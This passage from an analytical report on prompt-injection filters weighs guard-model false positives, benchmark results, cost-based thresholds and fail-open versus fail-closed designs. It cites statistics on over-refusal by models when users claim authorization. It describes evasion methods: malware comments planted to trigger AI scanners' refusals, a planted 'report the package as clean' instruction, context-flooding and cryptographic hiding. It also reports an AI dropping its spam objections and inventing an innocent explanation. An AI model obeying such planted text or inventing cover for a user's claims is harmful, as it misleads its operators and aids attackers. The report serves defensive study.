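| InjecGuard, Python | 1% | 36% |
| InjecGuard, other five assistants | 98–100% | 98–100% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 3–13% | 7–16% |

The last InjecGuard row may reflect swapped labels in the test software rather than a complete failure of the remedy for over-defence. The model blocked nearly everything harmless and passed nearly every attack, so it separated the two almost perfectly but labelled them the wrong way round. Fmops also appears reversed, since it blocked nothing here but nearly everything in Li and Liu's test. Someone should rerun both models before relying on these figures. ProtectAI v2's results are also poor, but they don't have this problem.

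Kholkar and Ahuja then trained a separate CaptureGuard model for each of three assistants. These models blocked at most 2% of harmless requests and missed almost no attacks. But GPT-4o had generated both the training and the test text. Outside this setting, CaptureGuard let through 79% of the harmless prompts in NotInject, compared with 87% for InjecGuard. An operator could use the same method to fit a filter to one application, but would need to test it on real requests to see whether it worked.

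### A programming tutor

Students are the usual attackers of a programming tutor, because they want it to hand over the complete solution. They are also the people who suffer when it blocks an honest question. Maiorano (2026), in *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors*, compared filters on 369 attacks and 111 harmless questions, all synthetic, in English and Brazilian Portuguese:

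| Filter | Attacks missed | Harmless questions blocked | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns only | 69.7% | 0% | 0.03 ms |
| Maiorano's layered filter | 46.3% | 0% | 2.5 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 38.5% | 3.6% | 74 ms |
| NeMo Guardrails | 0% | 16.2% | 1,471 ms |

Maiorano concludes that a school has to choose between security, usability and speed, and favours the layered filter because it blocked no legitimate questions. It was tested on only 111 of them, so its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 2.7%. The filter also missed 73% of the Portuguese attacks, compared with 25% of the English ones, largely because its patterns covered Portuguese poorly.

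The trade-off between security and usability looks much milder in Maiorano's tests of other settings. On a permissive setting, NeMo Guardrails blocked no harmless questions and missed only 2.4% of attacks, though it was still slow and incurred a charge for every call to a language model. Raising Prompt Guard 2's threshold from about 0.03 to 0.05 also eliminated its false blocks, and it then missed 40.7% of attacks, fewer than the layered filter. Maiorano found these settings on the same questions used for the comparison, so they need testing on new questions. Even so, a school concerned about NeMo Guardrails' 16% false-positive rate could change the setting that produced it.

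On the stricter setting, NeMo Guardrails blocked 6 of 21 harmless questions from simulated beginners and 5 of 20 from people changing careers, but only 1 of 22 from simulated attackers. These samples are small, but if the pattern held in a real class, the students who most needed help would get the most denials.

Maiorano also sent the 171 attacks that the layered filter missed to a tutor running on GPT-4.1. The model provider's own filter stopped 71, and the tutor refused or redirected the other 100. None of the 171 got even a partial solution from this tutor, according to an automatic check that could have overlooked subtle leaks.

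### Whose work gets blocked

An average false-positive rate hides large differences between users. Shire and Kim's DeBERTa detector blocked 1.2% of ordinary harmless text and 31% of the public prompts about security and related subjects. At those rates, it would block about 1.8% of legitimate messages in a shop where 2% of messages resemble those prompts, and about 25% in a security company where 80% do.

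Security researchers quote attacks in their work, and teachers need examples for lessons on prompt injection. Programmers routinely write commands, and on two of the three platforms Unit 42 compared, the only harmless prompts the input filters blocked were code reviews. People trying to make an application safer can also set off the filter. Shire and Kim's simplest detector gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that would resist hijacking.

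The operator may not notice any of this. A missed attack can turn into an incident that someone has to explain, whereas a user who gets a denial may give up or use another tool. At the shop's tool gate, a customer loses out because their complaint never reached the assistant, and they get no reply, not even a denial message.

### Choosing a threshold by cost

A filter can be worth using even if 99 out of 100 requests it blocks are legitimate. Someone who is wrongly blocked may lose a minute rewording their request, while a successful attack could empty a bank account. In the example of one million requests, the filter makes about 105 false blocks for each attack it stops. If a missed attack does more than 105 times as much harm as a false block, the operator is better off with the filter, leaving aside the cost of running it.

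The same reasoning gives the threshold. If C_m is the cost of a missed attack and C_b the cost of blocking a legitimate item, then the expected cost per item is

cost = p(1 − D)C_m + (1 − p)F × C_b

The operator calculates this for each threshold and picks the threshold with the lowest result. In the shop's earlier example, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 stopped 30 more attacks a month and blocked 396 more legitimate emails. The lower threshold is better if a missed attack does more harm than 396 / 30 ≈ 13 false blocks. If attacks were a tenth as common, the lower threshold would stop only three more attacks and block about 400 more legitimate emails, so it would be better only if a missed attack did more harm than about 133 false blocks.

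For a single item with probability q of being an attack, the rule is to block when

q > C_b / (C_b + C_m)

If a missed attack does 99 times as much harm as a false block, the filter should block anything with more than a 1% chance of being an attack. But a guard model's score is rarely this probability. If a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts, and its scores are accurate for that mix, a score of 0.9 means the odds are 9 to 1 that a text is an attack. If only one live request in 10,000 is an attack, a request with the same score has about a 0.09% chance of being one.

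Lek and colleagues use a score that makes this correction easier. Their model estimates how probable the text would be if it were unsafe and if it were safe, and takes the logarithm of the ratio. For an attack filter, the rule would be to block when

log [P(text | attack) / P(text | harmless)] > log [(1 − p) / p] + log (C_b / C_m)

Lek and colleagues use a default threshold of zero, which is right if attacks and harmless items are equally common and the two errors are equally harmful. In the shop's mailbox, where 1% of emails carry an attack, the threshold should be log 99 ≈ 4.6 if the errors are equally harmful. If a missed attack were 99 times as harmful as a false block, the threshold would return to zero. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule could detect more attacks at the same false-positive rate if the probabilities were exact. A real guard model only estimates them, and Lek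 and colleagues note that operators often don't know how common attacks are.

The argument for tolerating false blocks is easy to overuse, because C_m should include only the damage that the filter prevents. If the main model would ignore nine out of ten attacks without the filter, the break-even ratio in the example of one million requests rises from 105 to about 1,050. False blocks can also become more harmful as they accumulate. If a person spent one minute reviewing each of that filter's 10,094 blocks, they would spend 168 hours to find 95 attacks. A reviewer who sees a hundred false alarms for every real attack will probably start approving them without reading.

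The harm from a filtering mistake also varies within one application. The shop could set a low threshold for emails in tasks where the assistant can issue refunds or write to outside addresses, and a higher one where it only summarizes them for an employee.

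## Why do attacks still get past the filter?

If the shop's tool gate lets through the email with the white paragraph, the operator needs to know why, because each cause has a different remedy. The gate and the assistant may have received different text. The gate's guard model may have been too weak to understand the paragraph, or may have followed its instructions. Or the paragraph may have looked like ordinary business.

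### The filter and the model receive different text

The text-only guards that never received a harmful picture are an extreme case of a mismatch between what the filter processes and what the main model processes. Plain text can cause a mismatch too, because a filter may cut a long document short or break unusual characters into tokens differently from the main model. In *Bypassing LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested six guard systems, including Microsoft's Prompt Shield and Meta's Prompt Guard. In some cases, their attacks evaded detection up to 100% of the time.

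Agents also read much more than emails and web pages. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of indirect injections against command-line agents, planted attacks in file names, configuration files, archives and command output. A filter that checks only documents would never receive some of these. The operator has to pass the filter exactly what the model will receive, from every source.

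### The filter is weaker than the model

A filter has to decide quickly and with little compute. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes the resulting imbalance, in which the filter accepts or rejects a text after a fairly shallow analysis while the model may reason about it at length. The model can therefore interpret an instruction that the filter can't. Maiorano's tutoring filter had a mild form of this problem, missing far more attacks in Portuguese than in English.

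A more capable guard model would help, but Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) points out that a guard as powerful as the main model makes every request slower and more expensive.

The filter also has less information because, according to *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), an external guard can't observe what happens inside the model. This limit depends on who runs the model. Anthropic's linear probe reads the model's internal activity, but a shop that rents a model from someone else usually can't do this. A filter can still stop an agent's proposed email before it's sent, so the paper's claim that the attack has already succeeded by the time the guard checks the response is too strong for agents.

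### The filter obeys the text it judges

A language model used as a judge receives its instructions and the suspicious text in one stream, just as the main model does. Red Hat asks why an attacker who can trick the main model couldn't also trick the judge. It gives no success rate for such attacks, but the argument follows from how language models work. A small classifier only produces a score, so it can't obey instructions in the same way, though an attacker's wording can still lower that score. Limiting a judge to "allow" or "block" stops it from doing anything else the attacker wants, but the attacker may only need it to answer "allow".

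Suppose 10% of attacks would work on the judge and 10% would work on the main model. If these failures were independent, 1% of attacks would get past both, but if the same attacks worked on both, 10% would. An operator who uses one model for both jobs should expect a rate closer to 10%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a better arrangement, which some of the company's products use. One filter checks tool results before the model acts on them, and another checks the tool calls the model proposes. Anthropic says an attack has to defeat both independently. Both filters may still miss the same attack, but text that hides an instruction from the first does not necessarily hide the resulting action from the second.

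### The attack looks like ordinary work

In August 2026, Talos, Cisco's threat research team, reported on prompt logs that attackers left behind while using tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Most of the time, the attackers said they had permission, and the model complied. Some spread a project over several sessions so that no single request revealed its purpose. Talos found no sophisticated encoding in the logs.

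One operator wanted to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The AI objected that the recipients hadn't signed up and that the subject lines implied a relationship that might not exist. When the operator claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of their own site, the AI dropped its objections and invented an innocent explanation for dataset names that pointed to other companies. A guard model reading the same conversation couldn't have checked the claim either.

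These findings concern AI tools' safeguards in general, including the models' own refusals, so they don't isolate the filter layer. They also come from logs that attackers left behind, and someone who gave up after one denial would have left little to find, so they can't be used to estimate what share of attackers the safeguards stop. They do show that a filter trained to recognise strange text would have missed much of what these attackers wrote.

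An honest security tester and a criminal may send the same words, so a better guard model won't solve this problem. The provider can check the person instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, says that vetted people and organisations can use the version with more permissive safeguards. The model still has some of the weakness that Talos found, since it accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

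### Two general guard models in INFUSE

Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of adding a general safety classifier to an agent. Before the agent received a file or the output of a command, Llama Guard 3 or Qwen3Guard checked the text for attempts to override instructions. If the classifier detected one, the software replaced the text with a fixed placeholder.

They ran this test on 20 attacks and up to ten tasks, which they had chosen because agents were especially vulnerable on them. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time on this subset, compared with an average of 19.6% across the whole benchmark. The table compares the guards with three defences that change what the main model reads:

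| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 44.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.8% |
| Rewriting text in neutral language | 41.9% |
| Labels around untrusted text | 25.7% |
| Repeated reminders to follow only the user's task | 14.3% |

The guards prevented about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. They are built to recognise harmful conversations, and an instruction to change a configuration file may not look harmful. The result is a reason not to use a chat-safety filter to detect injections, but it is weak evidence about detectors trained for that purpose, which Nguyen and colleagues did not test.

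Reminders cost the operator almost nothing and worked much better, but they cut one model's task completion rate by 17 percentage points, while raising another's by 42. The comparison is uneven because the researchers tested the last three defences on only seven tasks for four of the five models. GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether attacks had succeeded, also missed 24 of 60 successes in a sample that people checked. That sample deliberately included many difficult cases, but attacks may still have succeeded more often than the table suggests.

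### Fixed lists and adaptive attackers

A filter with a 99% detection rate on a list of 100 attacks still misses one, and an attacker who finds that one can use it every time. The rate covers only attacks that somebody has already written, whereas an adaptive attacker looks for one that works. Each denial can help the attacker by showing which attempt failed.

Attacks on a list also tend to work best on the systems they were written for. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 cases in which an attack had compromised their simple test agent and replayed them in Claude Code and Codex, with the same models and tasks. Only 22% succeeded again. Some of the others might also have failed if repeated on the original agent. Still, a tester who stopped there could conclude that these products resist most of the attacks, whereas an attacker would revise the ones that failed.

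The best recent list of attacks is probably the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which the security company Gray Swan built with AI developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On the July 2026 version, which had 1,130 attacks, an attacker had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts. On the September version, which had 1,804 attacks, the chance was 4.8%. The setup had also changed, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

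Claude Fable 5.1 did better, at 1.0%. But Anthropic notes that models do worse on this benchmark if competitors attacked them while creating it, because the attacks are often tailored to their targets. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that were not targets, so the 1.0% measures resistance to attacks developed against other models.

Anthropic also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks with experience. On the July list, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time. Shade's attempts against the same model succeeded 7.0% of the time in coding tasks and 7.1% when the model operated a computer through its screen. None of these tests used the injection filter. The scenarios differ, so the fourteenfold gap isn't due to adaptation alone, but it is far too large for an operator to treat 0.5% as a safe estimate.

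Anthropic then repeated the Shade tests with its filter on tool results switched on. Shade made 200 attempts at each scenario. These are the results for models using extended reasoning:

| Model and task | Attempts that succeeded, no filter | Attempts that succeeded, with filter | Scenarios breached, no filter | Scenarios breached, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
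| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

For Opus 4.8 in coding, the filter stopped 70% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded but protected only about a third of the vulnerable scenarios. The second figure matters more if the attacker can keep trying. Shade breached 15 of the 40 scenarios (37.5%), with its successes concentrated in some scenarios while others were never breached. If every attempt had the same independent 2.09% chance of success, 200 attempts would breach a scenario 98.5% of the time. An operator can't tell from an average success rate whether their own application resembles the scenarios that were breached or the ones that held out.

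The newer model without a filter also resisted attacks better than the older model with one. This comparison probably overstates Opus 5's advantage, at least in coding, where Shade had trained on earlier models. Still, an operator who can switch to a more resistant model may gain more protection by doing so than by adding a filter.

A perfect score also needs careful interpretation. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5's browser agent in 129 test scenarios. This is a very good result, but with 129 trials, the true attack success rate for similar scenarios could still be as high as 2.3%. In its September browser test, Anthropic used attacks generated against Claude Opus 4.7. If the July test of 129 scenarios did the same, its result shows that old attacks no longer work, but not whether new ones would.

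The adaptive tests have the opposite bias and tend to overstate how often real attacks would succeed. Shade can practise on the test scenarios and try hundreds of times, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with each attempt.

### A mathematical limit

Could a good enough filter catch everything? Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models, no input filter much faster than the model can do so. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message that anyone can recover, but only after a long computation. One version relies on the function

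f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two large secret primes, p and q. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to square r again and again, t times in a row, and extra processors don't help. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can first shrink the exponent:

e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1)

Then r^e mod n gives the same answer in far fewer steps. In a small example with p = 3, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, squaring 2 ten times modulo 33 gives 16. The shortcut reduces 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to e = 4, and 2⁴ is also 16. With very large primes and a very large t, the maker still finishes quickly while everyone else has to wait.

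In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle. The locked request looks random, so the attacker can use it in place of the random choices that go into generating an ordinary prompt, and the finished prompt looks harmless. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the request, but the filter has too little time even to detect that the prompt contains one.

The theorem depends on several assumptions. Time-lock puzzles must exist, which cryptographers assume but have not proved. Harmless prompts must be varied enough to conceal the message. The filter must be much faster than the model and have no access to the model's internals. The model must also look for these hidden messages and obey them. Ball and colleagues construct such a model and admit that its behaviour is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real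 ones. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts through a flaw that had seemed theoretical.

This is a fair warning, but the theorem establishes only that such models exist. It does not show that any deployed model behaves this way or give a miss rate for a real filter. Red Hat overstates the result when it says researchers have proved that guardrails will always be vulnerable. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) extends the argument from constructed models to guards in live services.

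The theorem also leaves room for better designs, because it doesn't cover filters that read the model's internal activity, like Anthropic's probe, or filters with as much computing power as the model. Ball and colleagues object that developers would have to make sure a filter that powerful was safe too, and could use it in place of the model. But an operator might reasonably pay to run such a filter on a few risky actions without wanting to replace the main model.

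They prove a similar result for output filters, including ones that run for longer than the model. This result assumes that harm itself is very hard to recognise, as it might be in a complicated business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. They say an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. The result therefore doesn't apply to the shop's rule that an email may go only to the customer on the ticket.

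### What an imperfect filter is good for

An imperfect filter can still be useful. Red Hat compares guardrails to web application firewalls, which it calls a safety net for known attacks and no substitute for a secure application. Known attacks are worth stopping because attackers can easily copy them.

New attacks also take more attempts to succeed when the filter is on. At the average success rates for Opus 4.8 in coding, Shade needed about 14 attempts per success without the filter and about 48 with it. Each attempt gives the operator another chance to notice the attack, and each blocked attempt leaves a record of its content and source. Investigators can use these records to find related attempts that got through.

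Repeated attempts are less likely to expose an attacker who targets many people at once. If an attacker sends the same email to 1,000 inboxes, each operator may receive only one copy. At Opus 5's average rates in the coding test, about six copies would succeed without the filter and about two with it. No operator would see a suspicious series of attempts, but a provider that screens traffic for all of them could.

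How much a filter helps depends heavily on its quality. In a test of browser agents, an adaptive attacker succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with Anthropic's older safeguards and 1.4% with its improved ones. The risk was much higher in another test, where Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts produced at least one breach 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

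A provider can also make a filter stricter, but the filter then blocks more legitimate requests. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic widened what it calls the safety margin, a band of harmless and low-risk requests that its classifiers block to be more certain of catching dangerous ones.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

If David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre is right that developers may never prevent prompt injection completely, they have to design applications assuming that the model will sometimes obey an attacker. Kim and colleagues explain that an agent with access to more sensitive data or more powerful actions is more useful, but also more dangerous when an attack succeeds.

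Red Hat describes a rule, proposed by Tim Kellogg, for limiting that danger. An agent may read untrusted content, access sensitive systems, or change things and send data out, but it should never be able to do all three. The shop's assistant breaks this rule because it reads strangers' emails, looks up order histories and sends messages. If it could only save drafts for an employee to send, the white paragraph might still lead to a bad draft, but the order history would not leave the shop unless the employee sent it.

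A stricter design uses two agents. The first reads the email but can't take any actions, and it can pass on only fixed kinds of data, such as an order number and a complaint type from a list. The second can act on that data but never receives the email. The white paragraph can't reach the second agent because there is no field for free text. An attacker could still get the first agent to choose "lost parcel" when the parcel had arrived, and a customer's unusual but legitimate request might not be passed on. Red Hat adds that developers have to build this separation into each application, which makes it harder to adopt than a filter.

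Restricting a model's actions can also fail to stop attacks. Nguyen and colleagues adapted Progent and CaMeL, two systems that allow only actions consistent with the user's task. Neither measurably reduced attack success on any of the five models, and with Progent the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1%. Progent also cut completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which the researchers measured task completion.

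Part of the explanation may be how the judge measured compromise. It counted an agent as compromised if the agent adopted the attacker's goal, even if it failed to achieve it, so a restriction that blocked the harmful command could prevent damage without improving the score. The agents also did everything through a command line, where one tool can read files, change them and contact outside servers, so it is hard to write a rule that permits only the task. On AgentDojo, where each tool has a narrow purpose, removing unneeded tools limited attacks without reducing useful work. The shop's assistant has only a few such tools, so it is much easier to restrict than a coding agent.

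## Can an outsider make the filter block on purpose?

An outsider can make the filter block on purpose if it reads anything they wrote. An attacker usually gains nothing from a chatbot's denial, but the shop might also use a model to check refund claims for fraud. Someone making a false claim could then add a passage they expect the filter to block, so that the model never assesses the claim. If the shop's software pays every claim the model hasn't flagged, the attacker gets the refund without deceiving the model.

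The same thing can happen wherever a model screens material from strangers, such as when it scans code, sorts abuse reports or moderates posts. If a site leaves unchecked posts up, an abusive post that triggers the filter would stay online. If a site hides unchecked posts and checks whole discussions at once, one reply that triggers the filter could get everyone else's posts hidden.

### GuardBreaker

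*GuardBreaker*, a September 2026 post by the security company ESET, describes a script that the Russia-aligned hacking group UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. The script downloads and installs MATCHBOIL, a program that only this group uses and that delivers further malware. The attackers had added a comment to the script asking for help building a nuclear weapon. Computers skip comments when they run a script, so the request had no effect on the victim's machine. According to ESET, the attackers wanted to trigger an AI scanner's safety guardrails so that the scanner would stop before it reached the malicious code.

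ESET observed the script and the comment, and inferred the aim. The inference is strong because the comment has no other obvious use and the group's recent attacks also checked whether certain analysis tools were running. But there is no public evidence that the comment stopped a scanner. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) points out that public reporting names no AI model or security product that the technique got past. The comment also doesn't prove that the target used an AI scanner, since an attacker can easily add such a comment just in case.

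### Planted text in software packages

ESET compares GuardBreaker with earlier attempts in packages, ready-made software that programmers install from public collections. In June 2026, attackers put malware that steals passwords and access keys into packages on PyPI, the main collection for Python. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* reports that the malicious file began with a long comment containing fake system instructions and text likely to violate a model's safety policy. Socket says this can make a poorly designed scanner refuse, get confused or reach a verdict too early, but that ordinary detection methods still work, such as searching for known patterns and watching what the code does.

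StepSecurity, another security company, describes the planted text in the same campaign differently, as an instruction to the model to ignore the code below and report the package as verified and clean. A scanner's operator has to prepare for both refusals and false "clean" verdicts. Software can detect the missing verdict after a refusal, but a false "clean" looks like any other clean result. Neither company gives a success rate.

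The third case is a package on npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages. Its main file repeated one short phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context window (the most text it can process at once) before the model reached the malicious script. Socket says the package also contained comments meant to trigger safety rules. The repetition could defeat even a scanner with no safety filter. A scanner that rejects overlong inputs, as Uber's filter does, would also return no verdict.

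### Do scanners really stop?

Some do. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, describes a test by the security company JFrog on a file from a related wave of malware. The file opened with text resembling classified documents about weapons. The researchers gave the same file to several models:

| Model and setup | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude, in every setup tested | Blocked |
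| Gemini, through its programming interface | Blocked |
| Gemini chatbot | Malware found |
| ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen | Malware found |

In the blocked cases, the researchers could watch the model begin to point out the disguised code and the planted text before a refusal replaced its analysis. The guard had therefore blocked these responses, and the models were capable of finding the malware.

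Cohen concludes that the results depended on whether a guardrail came before the analysis. That is probably too simple, because ChatGPT has safety filters too. The results may have differed because the providers set their filters to block different things. The test used a single file in June 2026, and providers adjust their filters often. The test shows that planted text can stop a real model from delivering its analysis, but it doesn't show that GuardBreaker's much shorter comment would do so.

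*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes 84 malware samples that Talos collected from four families between January 2025 and July 2026. All of them contain text aimed at AI analysis. The best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. Some of the text tries to get a false "clean" verdict instead of a refusal, so that figure is not a refusal rate. The earliest example was a comment claiming only that the script was harmless and generated prime numbers. At least four other attackers copied it word for word into nine more scripts.

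A technique that works a third of the time is still worth trying if it takes no effort. Fetterman reassures defenders that they can always detect the text because it has to be in plain language. They can search for it, but a pattern list will miss new wordings.

### Reserved test strings

An attacker can't be sure that a sensitive topic will trigger a block, because that depends on the context and the provider's policy. A reserved test string is much more predictable. Anthropic, for example, has a fixed string that always makes Claude return a refusal, so that developers can test how their software handles one. Olejnik points out in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* that such a string can also end the call when it arrives in untrusted text, such as a document the model is supposed to assess.

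The damage is greatest when the model also decides which tools to run. If the call ends before that decision, the software runs no checks and collects no evidence. The record can also look like a normal completion, because Anthropic's streaming refusals don't register as errors.

This is the easiest trigger to defend against, because the operator knows the exact characters. Olejnik recommends filtering out reserved strings before the software assembles the prompt. The operator should also log each occurrence, although it isn't proof of an attack, since a developer's notes might legitimately quote the string.

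### Blocking other people's requests

In the malware cases, the attackers wanted their own material to go unexamined. An attacker may instead want to stop somebody else's work in a denial-of-service attack. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed how a guard model's false positives make this possible. In their main scenario, the attacker tampers with the template that an application adds to every prompt, perhaps by exploiting a software flaw or persuading the user to adopt a malicious template, so every legitimate request carries the attacker's text.

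With access to Llama Guard 3's internals, the researchers found text of about 30 characters that made it block over 97% of safe requests. Without that access, they still got 85% to 87% blocked when the text was always at the start or end of the prompt. GPT-4o had no separate guard in front of it, and the same method made the model itself refuse only 13% to 16%.

Zhang and colleagues also tried two existing defences on the guard models. Both reduced the attack's success but did more harm than good, because the guards then caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones.

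Someone who can rewrite a user's template could probably do worse than cause denials. The finding matters more for agents, whose prompts regularly combine a stranger's text with a legitimate request. In the shop, one customer's email could stop the assistant from drafting replies to anyone who complained that morning.

### Safe or dangerous by default

If the software has only two outcomes, it has to treat a blocked item as either safe or dangerous. Engineers call the first failing open and the second failing closed. Suppose a company scans 100 files, and one of them triggers a denial. The damage depends on the rule and on how the software submits the files:

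| How the software submits the files | Released unexamined, if blocked means safe | Withheld unexamined, if blocked means dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| One file per request | 1 | 1 |
| All 100 in one request | 100 | 100 |
| One at a time, stopping at the first denial, on file 40 | 61 | 61 |

With one file per request, failing closed looks much better. The company goes without one file, whereas failing open releases the file that the attacker wanted to get through. When the software submits all 100 files together, failing open lets the other 99 past the scanner as well, and failing closed withholds 99 files that may be good. If the system fails closed, an attacker can also cause more trouble by sending many files or by getting the text into one file that many people need.

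Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, measured both rules on a shopping agent. Its guard was a language model that wrote out an analysis before each action. Text planted in the web pages made that analysis so long that the guard often reached no verdict within the 30-second limit. The agent attempted ten tasks under each condition:

| Condition | Tasks completed | Checks that ran out of time |
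|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 | 0 |
| Attack, unchecked actions allowed | 6 | 17 |
| Attack, unchecked actions blocked | 3 | 34 |

When the software allowed unchecked actions, the agent entered payment details and submitted a purchase without review. When the software blocked unchecked actions, it stopped 34 of the agent's 55 actions. A tester who counted only completed tasks would have ranked the system best when it was under attack and letting payments through unreviewed, although a difference of one or two completions means little with only ten tasks. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the time limit let through legitimate actions that the guard had been wrongly blocking.

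They conclude that the attacker wins whichever default the operator chooses. That may be true of an agent that has to act within seconds. But a scanner working through a queue of files can usually wait, so its operator can instead hold the file and examine it another way.

### Recording an item as not assessed

The software therefore needs a third result, "not assessed", for every item that ends without a verdict, whether because of a refusal, a time limit or excessive length. Cohen calls a refusal a null result, and Olejnik would mark the item "assessment incomplete". The software should release an item only after an explicit "safe" verdict. Many scanners could get this wrong through a single line of code that approves a file whenever the response contains no warning.

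The software should also send each item in a separate request with no shared history, so that a denial affects only that item. It needs to limit how long each check can take. In another of Zhou and colleagues' tests, several agents shared one guard, and a single poisoned check occupied it for more than 12 minutes. Agents doing harmless work waited about two minutes for their turn.

An item without a verdict should then go to a tool that isn't a language model, because it has no safety rules for the planted text to trigger. For code, this could be a program that searches for suspicious structures, or a sandbox, an isolated computer where the file can run without doing harm. Cohen says the JFrog file could be spotted without any AI. It ran code on installation, although the package supposedly contained only type definitions, which have nothing to run. For the shop's refund claims, the equivalent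 would be looking up the parcel in the courier's records.

It's better to run these checks on every item, because text wrongly judged clean causes no denial and so would never trigger a retry. ESET's head of AI, Juraj Janosik, similarly argues in Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* that some of the other layers may be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models. ESET sells such layers, but JFrog's test supports him.

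Cohen also recommends putting the file inside a clearly marked block and telling the model that everything in it is material to analyse. This may help the main model, although models don't reliably respect such markings. It is less likely to help with a separate filter that scans the whole input. Claude's filter blocked JFrog's file however the researchers supplied it. A security team may do better to ask its provider for more permissive safeguards, which Anthropic offers to some vetted organisations.

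A person has to review whatever remains unresolved. Planted text is a useful clue, because few honest programmers write comments aimed at an AI scanner. The denial alone is weaker evidence, since ordinary security work sets off filters by accident.

An attacker could also try to overwhelm the reviewers. If someone submits 2,000 files that all trigger denials, and each takes five minutes to review, the reviewers have 167 hours of work. If the other tools can settle 95% of the files, 100 remain, which would take about eight hours. Grouping the files by sender would reduce the work further, because a reviewer who finds the same planted passage in the first few can hold the rest and limit that sender's submissions.

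## What should a blocked user be told?

Suppose the shop's assistant tries to issue a refund and the filter blocks it. The employee sees "I can't help with that" and doesn't know whether the amount was too high, the customer's email contained an attack or the software had a fault. If the employee were told that refunds above €200 need a manager's approval, they could fix the problem quickly, but a fraudster who saw the same message would know to keep claims below that limit.

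A generic denial gives an adaptive attacker less to work with because it doesn't name the rule, quote the words that triggered it or give the score. Quoting the blocked text might also put the attack string back into the conversation, where the main model would read it. Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) point out in *FORK* that CaMeL, one of the restrictive systems tested in INFUSE, removes error text that might contain an injection.

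Because attacks are rare, most people who get a denial have done nothing wrong. They can't correct a request if they don't know what triggered the filter. They also can't tell whether the request was blocked or the system failed, so many will send the same text again and get the same denial.

An operator can solve the second problem without giving a reason. The fixed message can say that a security check stopped the request and that sending it again unchanged won't help. It can also include a reference number that support staff can use to find the rule and the score in the log. An attacker learns little from this, since anyone who gets the same denial three times will guess that it isn't a fault.

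### How people respond to an unexplained denial

Wester and colleagues compared several styles of denial in a 2024 study, *"As an AI language model, I cannot"*. Participants rated brief denials without a reason as more frustrating and less useful than other styles, and generally preferred denials that redirected them. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng and colleagues had 480 people judge responses to 3,840 queries. Responses that gave general information but left out actionable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. A filter that can only pass or block requests can't write such a response, but it could send the request to a model that can.

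Both studies tested model refusals rather than guard blocks, though users often can't tell the two apart. They also measured people's opinions, which capture only part of the harm, since a denial can stop someone from finishing their work without upsetting them.

Users who aren't told why they were blocked have to guess what to change, and a sensible guess can make another refusal more likely. A security worker, for example, might add that they have permission to do the work. Scale Labs, the research group of the data company Scale AI, found that such statements made the models it tested more likely to refuse. When its researchers removed authorization language from prompts, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Refusals were most common when a prompt combined a claim of authorization with vocabulary typical of attacks. Describing an incident already under way reduced refusals slightly.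 Few users would have guessed that claiming authorization leads to more refusals, though these were refusals by models, so the figures may not apply to a separate filter.

### Why denials add up

Even a fixed message reveals that the filter blocked the item. The operator can't hide this, because the user asked for something and didn't get it. If an attacker thinks a request has probability q of being blocked, the average information in the answer, measured in bits, is

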